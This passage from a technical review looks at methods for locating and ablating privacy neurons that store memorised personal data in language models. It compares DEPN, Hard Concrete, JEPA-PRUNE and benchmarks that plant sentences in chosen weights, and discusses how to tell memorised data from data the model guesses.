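Chang and colleagues built a much larger table for single passages, the DEL benchmark. For each of two Pythia models, they collected 505 passages that the model could continue almost exactly for 48 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They tuned the methods on five passages and tested them on the rest. For each test passage, they selected and zeroed a fixed percentage of the feed-forward neurons in every layer except the bottom one, where ablation damaged recall indiscriminately. They then measured accuracy on the target passage and on the other memorised passages, as well as perplexity on 2,048 random sequences from the training text.

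Their most effective method, Hard Concrete, uses the same kind of on/off gates as Chen and colleagues' mask, but uses them to find a small set of neurons that lets the model keep reciting the target. Nothing in its training preserves the model's performance on other text, so any specificity in the results is not something the method was trained to produce.

The losses for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested, were as follows:

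| How they chose the neurons | Share ablated in each layer | Loss on target passage | Loss on other memorised passages | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | 29.2% | 3.8% | 0.16 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | 57.7% | 14.7% | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1% | 16.9% | 2.3% | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | 32.3% | 4.9% | 0.37 |
| Most active on the target | 0.5% | 26.8% | 8.1% | 0.45 |
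| At random | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

Ablating the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete made the model miss about 28 of the target's 48 tokens and about 7 of 48 in the average other passage. Ablating random sets, matched to the selected ones layer by layer, had almost no effect. The selected neurons therefore matter considerably more for the target than for other passages, but they are not specific to one record.

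When the same share of neurons is switched off, integrated gradients, the technique behind DEPN, seems to do less harm to other passages than Hard Concrete, but it also erases much less of the target. A fairer comparison is between Hard Concrete at 0.1% of neurons and integrated gradients at 0.5%, because they cause similar losses on the target (29.2% and 32.3%). At those settings, Hard Concrete does slightly less harm to other passages (3.8% against 4.9%). In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same comparison shows integrated gradients doing less harm (2.1% against 3.7%).

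Specificity also declines as the budget grows. When Chang and colleagues raised Hard Concrete's budget from 0.1% to 0.5%, the loss on the target doubled, while the loss on other passages nearly quadrupled. The most specific neurons may come first in the ranking, with more widely shared ones further down. Or the larger ablation may do more general damage, though the random sets suggest that the number of neurons alone is not enough to cause it.

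Chang and colleagues also chose neurons by zeroing each one by itself and ranking them all by the effect. Ablating the top 0.5% in GPT2-XL made the model lose 46.1% of the target, compared with 57.1% for Hard Concrete. The effects of removing neurons one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of removing them together, so researchers have to ablate the whole set whose specificity they want to test.

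The average loss on other passages hides large differences between them. For GPT2-XL, Chang and colleagues plotted the loss on individual passages for each set of neurons found by Hard Concrete. When they ablated the neurons for one mailing address, accuracy on other mailing addresses also fell substantially. Ablating the neurons for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible also reduced accuracy on the others. General damage would probably not follow subject matter like this.

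Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may fail to isolate the right neurons, or that the model may use the same neurons for related passages. Some of the literary quotations appear together on web pages, so the model may have learned them together. For addresses, the shared neurons might carry the format, the places or something else. Ablating them and testing the model on invented addresses would help show which. The result suggests that removing Ruth Okafor's address could also affect the model's recall of Tom Brandt's, although personal contact details made up only a small part of the collection.

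### Ablating one language's neurons and testing another

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* compares several neuron sets on the same kind of text, which Chen and colleagues did not do. Three models were fine-tuned on English records and then questioned in six languages. Leakage was measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), in which a token scores 1 if it is the model's top prediction, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

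These are the average scores on the records most at risk of leaking:

| Neurons zeroed | LLaMA3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 0.627 | 0.685 |
| Shared by all six languages | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.576 |
| Specific to the language of the question | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.604 |
| Specific to another language | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.655 |
| Random | 0.580 | 0.613 | 0.634 |

The row for the question's own language averages the diagonal cells of a full table of six neuron sets and six languages, where the neurons and the question share a language. The row for another language averages cells off the diagonal. In every model, zeroing the question's own neurons reduced leakage more than zeroing another language's. The difference was 0.079 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.018 in LLaMA3.1-8B, and the study gives no margin of error. These figures may also understate the true difference,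 because the study defines "language-specific" loosely enough that the "Spanish" neurons can include some that also serve French.

The shared neurons had the largest effect, but there were far more of them. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the shared set had 1,754 neurons, while each language's own set had between 327 and 412. Dividing the fall in leakage by the average number of neurons reverses the order in all three models. Per neuron, the set for the question's language had about 1.4 times the effect of the shared set in LLaMA3.1-8B, 3 times in Qwen2.5-7B and 3.5 times in LLaMA3.2-3B. These ratios are only rough because the effects of neurons don't simply add up, but they show why a comparison should switch off the same number of neurons in each condition.

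The results for random neurons are also hard to interpret. In LLaMA3.2-3B, switching off random neurons reduced leakage more than switching off another language's neurons did, but the study does not give the size of the random set for this comparison. If it was as large as the shared set, it had nearly five times as many neurons as the other language's set.

A separate experiment did use equal numbers of selected and random neurons, at three budgets. Averaged over the six languages, the falls in MRR were:

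| Model | Neurons | 500 zeroed | 1,000 zeroed | 2,000 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Selected | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Random | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Selected | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Selected | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Random | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.049 |

Zeroing the selected neurons had a larger average effect than zeroing random ones at every number of neurons tested. But with 2,000 neurons zeroed, the random sets produced 35% to 56% of the selected sets' effect. For Japanese questions to Qwen2.5-7B, the random set had the larger effect, reducing MRR from 0.607 to 0.562, while the selected set reduced it to 0.583. The study matched the sets by number of neurons but doesn't describe matching them by layer. Most of its privacy neurons were in the final layers, so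 some of the difference between the sets could come from which layers the neurons were in.

The table also lacks columns for non-private text. The study measured the effect on perplexity on validation text only when it zeroed the shared neurons and the question's own neurons together. Averaged over languages, perplexity rose by 12% in LLaMA3.1-8B, 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and 9% in LLaMA3.2-3B. The study gives no matching figure for random neurons or for either set alone. The neurons specific to Japanese may therefore be ones that the model uses to write anything in Japanese, whether or not it contains personal data.

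## Comparing each record with a copy that lacks the personal data

A matched copy is the same record with only the personal data changed. For a sentence about Ruth Okafor's email address, it is a closer control than a recipe, which also differs in topic, phrasing and format. A neuron might matter more for the address than for the recipe because of any of these differences. If a neuron contributes as much to the matched copy as to the original, it is probably helping with the rest of the sentence.

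In 2024, Wu and colleagues used matched copies with zeros in place of each phone number's digits, but only to calculate how far to shift neurons they had already chosen. A later student project at Yale cast some doubt on whether the copies were needed. *SEA privacy* (djdumpling, 2025) reports that shifting 759 neurons in GPT-Neo 1.3B this way reduced leakage, measured by mean reciprocal rank, by 43.2%. Another write-up of the project, by cobylk, reports that random noise reduced it by 42.9%. In that model, disturbing the neurons seems to have mattered more than the direction of the shift.

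### What each replacement tests

Take the sentence "The email address of Ruth Okafor is ruth.okafor4471@halden.example". A researcher can replace the address in at least three ways:

| Replacement | What the copy keeps | What still differs | Sense of "specific" it comes closest to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank | The sentence | The kind of detail, its format and the exact string | Privacy specificity |
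| A type label, such as EMAIL | The sentence and the kind of detail | The format and the exact string | Privacy specificity, without credit for knowing that an email address belongs there |
| An invented address | The sentence, the kind of detail and the format | The exact string, and whether the model has seen it before | Value specificity |

A neuron that produces the @ sign contributes more to the original record than to a copy in which a blank or a label replaces the email address, so it would look like a privacy neuron in either comparison. Comparing the original with a copy that contains an invented address would rule the neuron out, because both have an @ sign.

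Even comparing a record with a copy that has an invented address can't rule out a neuron that responds to any string the model has seen before. Such a neuron would pass this test on both Ruth Okafor's record and Tom Brandt's. To test whether neurons are specific to one record or one category of data, researchers still have to ablate one set of neurons and measure the effect on other people's data or on other kinds of data.

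### How JEPA-PRUNE scores a neuron

Shaaban and Elmahallawy use matched copies to choose the neurons. Their method, JEPA-PRUNE, uses two models, each made by adding a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to the same frozen base model. The private model trains on the real records. The public model trains only on copies without the personal data, so it serves as a reference for what a model can learn from the records without learning whom they are about.

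The public model sees each record in two forms. In the surrogate copy, $x^{\text{sur}}$, invented values replace the personal data. In the masked copy, $x^{\text{mask}}$, a generic blank replaces them. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(x^{\text{sur}}) + \lambda\left[1 - \cos\left(P(h^{\text{sur}}),\, h^{\text{mask}}\right)\right]$$

The first term is ordinary next-token prediction on the surrogate copy. In the second, $h$ is the model's internal vector at the last token of the record, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A simple trainable map $P$ is applied to the surrogate copy's vector, and training brings the result closer in direction to the masked copy's vector. This should make the vectors depend less on which name a record contains. Shaaban and Elmahallawy set $\lambda$ to 2. The second term comes from methods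 called joint-embedding predictive architectures, hence "JEPA".

The method then takes a record $x$ that the private model leaks and makes a third kind of copy, $x^{\text{type}}$, in which labels such as FIRSTNAME replace the personal data. The public model reads this copy and produces the reference vector $h^{\text{ref}}$. For any input $z$, the private model's distance from the reference is

$$J(z) = 1 - \cos\left(h^{\text{priv}}(z),\, h^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

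A neuron's contribution is the amount by which the distance falls when a researcher ablates the neuron:

$$C_i(z) = J(z) - J(z;\, h_i = 0)$$

The method estimates this with integrated gradients, once for the original record and once for the labelled copy. The selection score is the difference between the two contributions divided by their total size:

$$S_i = \frac{C_i(x) - C_i(x^{\text{type}})}{|C_i(x)| + |C_i(x^{\text{type}})| + \epsilon}$$

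The division matters because a few very active neurons can dominate both contributions. With invented numbers and a stabiliser $\epsilon$ of 0.1, two neurons might compare as follows:

| Neuron | Contribution on the original | Contribution on the copy | Raw difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 1.60 = 0.06 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40 |

Neuron A has the larger raw difference, but neuron B scores higher because most of A's contribution remains when the personal data is removed.

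The stabiliser $\epsilon$ keeps neurons with negligible contributions from scoring highly. A neuron with contributions of 0.0009 and 0.0001 would score 0.80 without it, the same as neuron B, but scores 0.008 with it. For each record, JEPA-PRUNE sets $\epsilon$ to the median total contribution across neurons, so a neuron with a below-median total cannot score above 0.5.

The method discards neurons whose contribution to the distance on the original record is zero or negative, and neurons that contribute at least as much on the copy as on the original. It then combines the results from up to 100 leaked records, using the same kind of vote as DEPN, and ablates the neurons with the most votes.

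Like the mask of Chen and colleagues, this procedure selects partly for privacy specificity, since it excludes neuron A, which may contribute more to the leak. The score is also based only on a vector at the end of the record, which a neuron can change without changing the name the model writes, so the chosen neurons still need an ablation test.

### Results against random ablation

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested five models on synthetic text, court records and Yelp reviews, with 5,000 training records from each source. Their main measure is again how often an attacker picks the right name from 50 candidates. Their control is a random set of neurons, matched layer by layer to the selected ones.

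The table shows the attacker's accuracy after ablating 1.6% of neurons, except for DEPN, which selects its own number of neurons, often fewer. The numbers in parentheses are perplexity on unseen text divided by its value before ablation.

| Model and text | No ablation | Random | JEPA-PRUNE | DEPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, synthetic | 11.96% | 5.98% (1.11) | 4.65% (1.79) | 2.66% (1,942) |
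| Gemma-2-2B, synthetic | 40.86% | 21.59% (1.15) | 8.64% (0.86) | 2.99% (258) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, synthetic | 17.28% | 9.63% (1.18) | 5.32% (1.45) | 3.32% (144) |
| Mistral-7B, synthetic | 49.17% | 29.57% (1.02) | 6.64% (0.89) | 1.99% (145) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic | 12.29% | 10.30% (1.10) | 5.98% (1.15) | 2.66% (1,474) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, court records | 26.58% | 25.25% (1.21) | 8.64% (5.16) | 1.99% (2,033) |
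| Gemma-2-2B, court records | 48.50% | 40.20% (1.06) | 26.25% (1.16) | 3.32% (128) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, court records | 42.19% | 35.88% (1.10) | 24.92% (1.16) | 7.31% (114) |
| Mistral-7B, court records | 59.47% | 53.49% (1.03) | 33.89% (0.99) | 5.98% (26) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, court records | 36.21% | 36.21% (1.04) | 28.24% (1.11) | 4.32% (2,560) |

JEPA-PRUNE reduced leakage more than random ablation did in every row. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, it did so with little or no increase in perplexity on unseen text.

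A different attack gave the same result. Shaaban and Elmahallawy had Gemma-2-2B generate 10,240 texts without a prompt and counted the names in them that came from the synthetic training records, excluding any that the base model also produced. The texts contained 474 such names before ablation, 59 after JEPA-PRUNE, and 489 after random ablation. The neurons therefore matter for more than the ranking task used to find them.

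#### What the results say about record specificity

Shaaban and Elmahallawy conclude that the selected neurons carry the memorised names themselves, but their results suggest that the neurons more likely help the model recall names in general. They chose the neurons using separate records from the 301 on which they measured leakage. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on neurons chosen from only ten synthetic records reduced accuracy on the 301 from 40.86% to 12.62%. Unless the same names recur throughout the data, neurons that carried ten people's names would not have reduced leakage for hundreds of other people.

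Privacy neurons also seem to help the model recall memorised text that is not private. Ablating 0.8% of Gemma-2-2B's neurons raised perplexity on the non-private words in the synthetic training records by 58%, compared with 21% for random ablation. Perplexity on the non-private words of unseen records fell by 29%. The model had lost some of what it had memorised about its training records, private or not, and had become better at predicting new ones. This is good for an engineer who wants to remove personal data, but it is evidence against these neurons being specific to PII.

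#### Where random ablation did about as well

Llama-3.2-1B is the clearest failure:

| Neurons ablated | Synthetic text: accuracy | Synthetic text: perplexity ratio | Court records: accuracy | Court records: perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.96% | 1.00 | 26.58% | 1.00 |
| Random, 0.8% | 10.30% | 1.04 | 24.92% | 1.07 |
| Random, 1.6% | 5.98% | 1.11 | 25.25% | 1.21 |
| Random, 3.2% | 3.65% | 1.48 | 21.26% | 1.18 |
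| JEPA-PRUNE, 0.8% | 5.98% | 1.15 | 23.59% | 1.13 |
| JEPA-PRUNE, 1.6% | 4.65% | 1.79 | 8.64% | 5.16 |
| JEPA-PRUNE, 3.2% | 2.99% | 5.44 | 4.65% | 27.38 |

On synthetic text, ablating a random 1.6% of neurons protected names just as well as ablating the 0.8% that JEPA-PRUNE selected, and it raised perplexity slightly less. On court records, ablating a random 3.2% did slightly better than ablating JEPA-PRUNE's 0.8%, at a similar perplexity. The selected neurons each have more effect on average, but at these percentages, deleting more neurons at random could give about the same result.

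The results favour the method when very few neurons are ablated. Ablating just 125 selected neurons, or 0.08% of the total, reduced accuracy on synthetic text to 6.98% and raised perplexity by only 0.7%. Ablating 1,311 random neurons left accuracy at 10.30% and raised perplexity by 3.9%. A small group of neurons in this model may therefore be fairly specific to memorised names, while those ranked lower may be less specific.

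On Yelp reviews, ablating 0.8% of the same model's neurons with JEPA-PRUNE raised perplexity 55-fold, while ablating 1.6% raised it only 12-fold. The larger set should contain the smaller one, so removing more neurons apparently reversed part of the increase.

Small differences in these tables mean little, because an accuracy of 5.98% is 18 names out of 301 and 5.32% is 16. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also used only one random seed. On court records, the random 3.2% raised perplexity less than the random 1.6%, which suggests that the results vary from draw to draw.

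### DEPN on the same models

Wu and colleagues reported that DEPN could reduce leakage without affecting a model's performance. But when Shaaban and Elmahallawy retested it, perplexity rose at least 26-fold. This makes DEPN's low leakage figures uninformative, because a model that can barely write English will also fail to pick the right name.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy adapted DEPN from BERT by scoring neurons on their effect on the log-probability of the private tokens given the preceding text. They gave DEPN the same leaked records as JEPA-PRUNE and otherwise kept DEPN's main settings.

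On Yelp reviews, DEPN selected about 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, or 0.03% of the total, and zeroing them raised perplexity 756-fold. Ablating more than 5,000 random neurons raised it by 33%. Language models can contain a few extremely active units that almost any text depends on, and DEPN's score would favour them because it multiplies by activation. If DEPN picked such units, the rise in perplexity is weak evidence about whether the other neurons that help produce a memorised name are also needed for ordinary text.

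Shaaban and Elmahallawy attribute the damage DEPN causes to its lack of a PII-free reference. That is plausible, but JEPA-PRUNE also differs from DEPN in other ways. It scores distance rather than probability, includes attention neurons, and divides by total contribution. Adding only that division to DEPN might have prevented much of the damage. Shaaban and Elmahallawy don't report testing this, or testing JEPA-PRUNE without the matched copy.

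To test how much the JEPA term matters, they trained a reference model on masked records without that term. With this reference model, ablating 0.8% of Gemma-2-2B's neurons left accuracy on synthetic text at 14.29%, compared with 9.30% for the full method and 31.23% for random ablation. Most of the advantage over random ablation therefore doesn't depend on the JEPA term.

DEPN has also done much less harm in another study of the same model families. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, it raised perplexity on English text by 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.77 to 23.88, and by 9% in Llama-3.2-3B. Leakage also fell, from a mean reciprocal rank of 0.62 to 0.49 in the larger model. In the retest, perplexity rose at least 1,474-fold in the larger model and at least 46-fold in the smaller one. The studies used different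 records, but a gap this large probably comes from how each adapted DEPN or set its thresholds. The 26-fold figure therefore shows only that one reasonable version of DEPN can break a model.

### Neurons found from names, tested on other categories

Shaaban and Elmahallawy also ran the kind of category test that Chen and colleagues left out. They ablated the 1,000 neurons they had identified using leaked names in Llama-3.2-1B, then repeated the attack on other categories in the synthetic text. Each time, the attacker had to pick the hidden item from 50 candidates of the same category.

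| Category | Records attacked | Before ablation | JEPA-PRUNE | DEPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person names | 301 | 11.96% | 5.32% | 3.32% |
| Locations | 181 | 15.47% | 13.26% | 1.10% |
| Organisations | 301 | 33.89% | 33.55% | 1.33% |
| Products | 251 | 47.01% | 39.44% | 0.00% |

The number of correct names fell from 36 to 16, while organisations went from 102 to 101 and locations from 28 to 24. These neurons therefore mattered more for names than for organisations. The number of correct products also fell, but most of that drop came from pieces of web-browser identification text, such as "Mozilla", which the tagging program had mistaken for products. With DEPN, every category collapsed in the same test, which is what an unspecific ablation looks like.

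This is better evidence for category specificity than a low overlap between neuron sets, but Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested only one direction. They didn't find neurons from organisations and test them on names, so names may simply be easier to disrupt in this model. They also used only one model and one source of text, and ran no random ablation for the other categories.

Another difficulty is that the model may not have memorised the organisations. A sentence can give strong clues to which company it is about, and ablating neurons that help recall memorised data would not stop the model from using those clues. For names, the public model, which never trained on the real ones, picked the right one only 1.33% of the time, so the private model's 11.96% must come mostly from memory. Without the same figure for organisations, we can't tell whether the model still predicts them after ablation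 because other neurons store them or because it guesses them from context.

### Guessed and recalled data

Guessing is a particular problem for email addresses. Suppose most staff at Halden have addresses of the form first.last@halden.example. A model trained on a few of them can produce tom.brandt@halden.example even if Tom Brandt's address was not in its training data. A researcher who takes this as a leak and looks for the neurons responsible will find ones that copy a name from the prompt and add the company's domain. Ablating them will damage every colleague's address. The researcher will conclude that privacy neurons are not record-specific, although the model never stored Tom Brandt's address.

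Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) showed in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* that many email addresses can be guessed from common patterns. They left out addresses at Enron's own domain because the company's first.last pattern made them too easy to guess. For each of 3,238 other addresses, they gave GPT-Neo the person's name and five examples from the same domain. The largest model got 37.06% right, but a simple rule that applied common patterns got 46.85%.

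Models do recall some addresses. When Huang and colleagues gave the largest model the 200 tokens that preceded each address in training, it produced 285 correctly. The 42 that followed no standard pattern are the most convincing cases of memory. The other 243 did follow one, so the model could have either remembered or guessed them.

Guessing also seems to affect work on privacy neurons. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used the Enron emails to score how highly GPT-2 ranked the tokens of each email address, on a scale up to 100. The memorised addresses averaged 88.47. When they trained the model again on text with all private data removed, the same addresses still averaged 39.47. A neuron selected for its effect on these addresses may therefore have contributed to the part of the score that doesn't depend on memorisation.

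#### How much of the answer is in the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer a model could copy. For a prompt $p$ and a private string $s$, their overlap score is

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest stretch of text that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

with adjustments for emails and phone numbers. They tested multilingual models in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens that came before the personal data in training. In the largest model, the overlap averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it completed correctly and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical one, such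 as a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

When the prompt gave a person's details but not the original text, about 80% of the email addresses the models got right were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. The models could also produce addresses that were not in their training data. Luo and colleagues point out that methods for editing privacy neurons start from apparent leaks without checking whether the model has memorised them.

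Their overlap score can't fully separate guesses from memorised data, though. Ignoring punctuation, the prompt "The email address of Ruth Okafor is" contains 10 of the 14 characters before the @ sign in her address, an overlap of 0.71. The other four are 4471, which a model would guess correctly about once in 10,000 attempts, so a model that produces them has almost certainly memorised them. A researcher who discards all records with high overlap will lose cases like this, but could keep them by scoring neurons only on the digits that the prompt doesn't contain.

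#### Separating the two before choosing neurons

Dentan and colleagues give a rule for separating guessed sequences from recalled ones in general text. They start with training sequences whose first 32 tokens lead a Pythia model to produce the next 32 exactly. A sequence counts as guessed if it continues a repeating or incrementing pattern, or if either of two measures of word overlap between the halves reaches 0.5. The others count as recalled.

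One of Dentan and colleagues' guessed examples is a series of drawing commands in which a number rises by one on each line. It appears only twice in the training data, while a recalled example, from a news article, appears 783 times. Dentan and colleagues trained networks on attention maps to classify sequences as guessed, recalled or non-memorised. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at least 89.0% for every class, compared with 64.7% for the worst class in an earlier four-class scheme.

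Selecting privacy neurons from a pool that mixes guessed and recalled records will probably give a mixture of two kinds of neurons. A researcher could select neurons for each group separately and compare what they do. However, Dentan and colleagues studied Pythia's attention on general text, so we don't yet know how well their rule works for personal data or feed-forward neurons.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy use a simpler filter. They keep a record only if the private model ranks the true name first and the base model, which was not trained on the records, does not. If the sentence itself reveals the name, the base model will probably rank it first too, and the filter will remove the record. The filter also removes mistagged words such as "Dear".

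The filter can't remove guesses based on patterns that the model learned during fine-tuning. The base model's training data doesn't mention Halden, so the model fails on Tom Brandt's address. After fine-tuning on his colleagues' emails, it can guess the address from the company's pattern, and the filter would count this as a memory. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied addresses that a model began to produce only after further training. These shared more text fragments with the later training data than other addresses with the same first name did. The later text may have led the model to produce addresses it had already memorised, or taught it to guess them, so the earlier model's failure doesn't prove that the model memorised the address during the later training.

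A stricter filter would compare the private model with one fine-tuned on the same records except Tom Brandt's. If the second model also produces his address, the first could have produced it without memorising it. Training a separate model for every person would be expensive, but a researcher could leave out a few hundred people's records at once.

### Fine-tuned models, taggers and placeholders

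All of JEPA-PRUNE's results come from fine-tuned models, which can be compared with a base model that has not trained on the records. Models also memorize personal data in pretraining. Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B, without fine-tuning, reproduced 13.6% of their 483 items of personal information exactly. This data is harder to study, because a researcher would have to repeat the pretraining on cleaned text to get a reference model without it. The neurons involved may also differ from those in JEPA-PRUNE's private models, because those models learned their records through small adapters in ten passes over the data.

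The quality of the matched copies depends on how accurately the personal data is tagged. The synthetic text came with labels, but Shaaban and Elmahallawy used an automatic tagger for court records and Yelp reviews. If the tagger misses a name, the name stays in the supposedly PII-free copy. The neurons associated with that name then contribute to both versions, so the score counts them as neurons for ordinary text. The public model also trains on the missed name, which makes it a weaker reference.

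A placeholder such as FIRSTNAME in the middle of a sentence is also unlike anything in the private model's fine-tuning data, so some neurons may respond differently just because the text is odd. In Llama-3.2-1B, the choice of placeholder barely changed how well the method protected names, but it did affect the damage to the model. Perplexity rose by 9.9% with type labels throughout, by 15.4% with generic blanks throughout, and by 35.7% when the reference vector came from a copy with blanks and the control contribution from a copy with labels. Shaaban and Elmahallawy suggest that the mixed version also removed neurons that respond to the difference between the placeholders.

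JEPA-PRUNE uses invented values only to train the public model. Each neuron's score compares a real name with a label, so a neuron that helps the model process any surname can still score highly. To test whether neurons are specific to particular values, a researcher would have to put an invented name in the copy that the private model reads and check which of the selected neurons still contribute more to the real name.

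## Checking the methods on models where the storage place is known

Nobody knows where GPT-Neo or Mistral-7B stores a memorised name, so researchers looking for privacy neurons can't check their answers directly. They can run a second method and see whether it picks the same neurons, but agreement doesn't show that either method is right. If DEPN and a learned mask each pick 200 neurons for Ruth Okafor's address and share 150 of them, both may have found where the model stores it, or both may favour neurons that are strongly active on any text. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call it circular to treat one attribution method's output as the right answer when testing another.

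Ablation partly avoids this circularity, because it measures what the model writes rather than a second score. But it can't reveal storage that a method missed. Quite different sets of neurons can also suppress the same names, as Shaaban and Elmahallawy found with two sets that were only half alike. Some researchers therefore choose the weights first, train the model so that only those weights can learn a new piece of text, and then check whether a method finds them.

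### Planting sentences in GPT-2 and Pythia

Chang and colleagues ran this check in their INJ benchmark, named for the injection of new information. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older text, so they could not have already memorised the sentences.

For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and randomly chose 1% of the output vectors $v_i$ from all the feed-forward layers. They trained only those vectors, with the usual training loss, until the model had memorised the sentence almost perfectly. Each vector belongs to one neuron, so the chosen vectors give a list of the neurons where the sentence was planted.

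A localisation method then receives the model and the sentence, and selects $k$% of the neurons in each layer. Its score is the share of the planted neurons that it finds:

$$\text{Recall@}k\% = \frac{|\text{planted} \cap \text{selected}|}{|\text{planted}|}$$

The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and 1% of them, about 369, are planted. Selecting 1% of the neurons at random would find about four of the planted ones. Integrated gradients, the technique behind DEPN, found about 75. Hard Concrete masks, which use the same gates as the masks of Chen and colleagues, found about 180.

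| How they chose the neurons | GPT-2: recall at 1% | GPT-2: recall at 5% | Pythia-6.9B: recall at 1% | Pythia-6.9B: recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete mask | 49.5% | 87.4% | 36.8% | 76.4% |
| Simpler mask, with gates that can settle between 0 and 1 | 48.1% | 80.7% | 39.9% | 66.5% |
| Zeroing each neuron by itself | 24.9% | 53.8% | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 49.9% | 12.8% | 27.2% |
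| Most active on the sentence | 3.0% | 13.3% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| At random | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Every method beat chance, and both masks clearly beat integrated gradients. Chang and colleagues think this is because a mask is trained over many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron separately. The masks were also much faster. On Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete took about a minute per passage and integrated gradients about 43 minutes.

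Selecting the same number of neurons from every layer helped all the methods a little, because random planting also spreads the neurons roughly evenly. When Chang and colleagues let the methods rank neurons from all the layers together, recall was lower overall. With equal selection, even a perfect method would score only about 93% at the 1% setting on GPT-2, because some layers happen to contain more planted neurons than the method may select there.

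#### What the recall figures imply for privacy neurons

At the 1% setting, a method selects as many neurons as the researchers planted, so recall is also the share of selected neurons that are correct. In Pythia-6.9B, about 87% of the neurons that integrated gradients selected and 63% of those that Hard Concrete selected had unchanged vectors.

This weakens negative results about specificity. A researcher might use integrated gradients to select neurons for a memorised string, ablate them, and find that the model also gets worse at recipes. If training stored the string in only one in eight of those neurons, the result reveals little about whether that eighth is specific to the string.

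Picking an unplanted neuron isn't always a mistake, though, because the model also needs neurons it already used for English to recite the sentence. INJ counts these neurons as wrong because it tests whether a method finds where the new information was stored.

The figures also don't apply directly to the published privacy-neuron methods, because INJ doesn't test DEPN's vote over many records, and Chen and colleagues train their gates towards a different goal. INJ supports the narrower conclusion that gates of this kind can locate stored text better than scores for single neurons.

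Hard Concrete's advantage over integrated gradients also depends on how much of the model holds the sentence. When Chang and colleagues planted the sentence in only 0.1% of the vectors, recall at 0.1% on GPT-2 was almost tied, at 56.4% for Hard Concrete and 53.5% for integrated gradients. On Pythia-6.9B the gap remained, at 46.4% against 29.3%.

#### Planted neurons that do no work

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the planted neurons may contribute nothing to the memory. The training signal for an output vector $v_i$ is proportional to its neuron's activation $h_i$. If the activation stays near zero throughout the sentence, the vector will barely change, or will change without affecting what the model writes. The neuron is still labeled as planted in INJ, so a method that correctly leaves it out loses recall.

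Planting fewer vectors reduces this problem, because the model then has to use a larger share of them. That may be one reason recall rose at 0.1%.

It may also explain why picking the most active neurons worked surprisingly well in Pythia-6.9B with 0.1% planted, where it found 34.0% of the planted neurons, more than integrated gradients did. Active neurons can store new information when only output vectors may change. But Chang and colleagues measure activity by multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector, and planting may have made those vectors longer. In that case the method partly detects the planting, which would not help find a naturally memorised string.

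#### Knowing the place does not make it specific

INJ provides a true answer about storage and none about specificity. Chang and colleagues drew the planted neurons at random from a trained model, where they already had other functions. A neuron that helped with city names before the planting still helps with them afterwards. Its vector is now

$$v_i = v_i^{\text{old}} + \Delta v_i$$

and only $\Delta v_i$ belongs to the new sentence. Zeroing the neuron removes both parts. A method could find every planted neuron and the set might still fail an ablation test on ordinary text.

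With a planted model, unlike an ordinary one, the researcher has the old weights and can remove only the addition by restoring $v_i^{\text{old}}$. Comparing this with zeroing would show how much of the damage to other text comes from losing the neuron's earlier function. Chang and colleagues don't report this comparison. INJ also contains no personal data, because its sentences are encyclopedia-style definitions.

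### LACUNA and the precision of unlearning

LACUNA does use personal data. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 invented people from a synthetic dataset, each with details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence. They split the people into six groups of 200 and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, with no overlap between groups. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks from the selection.

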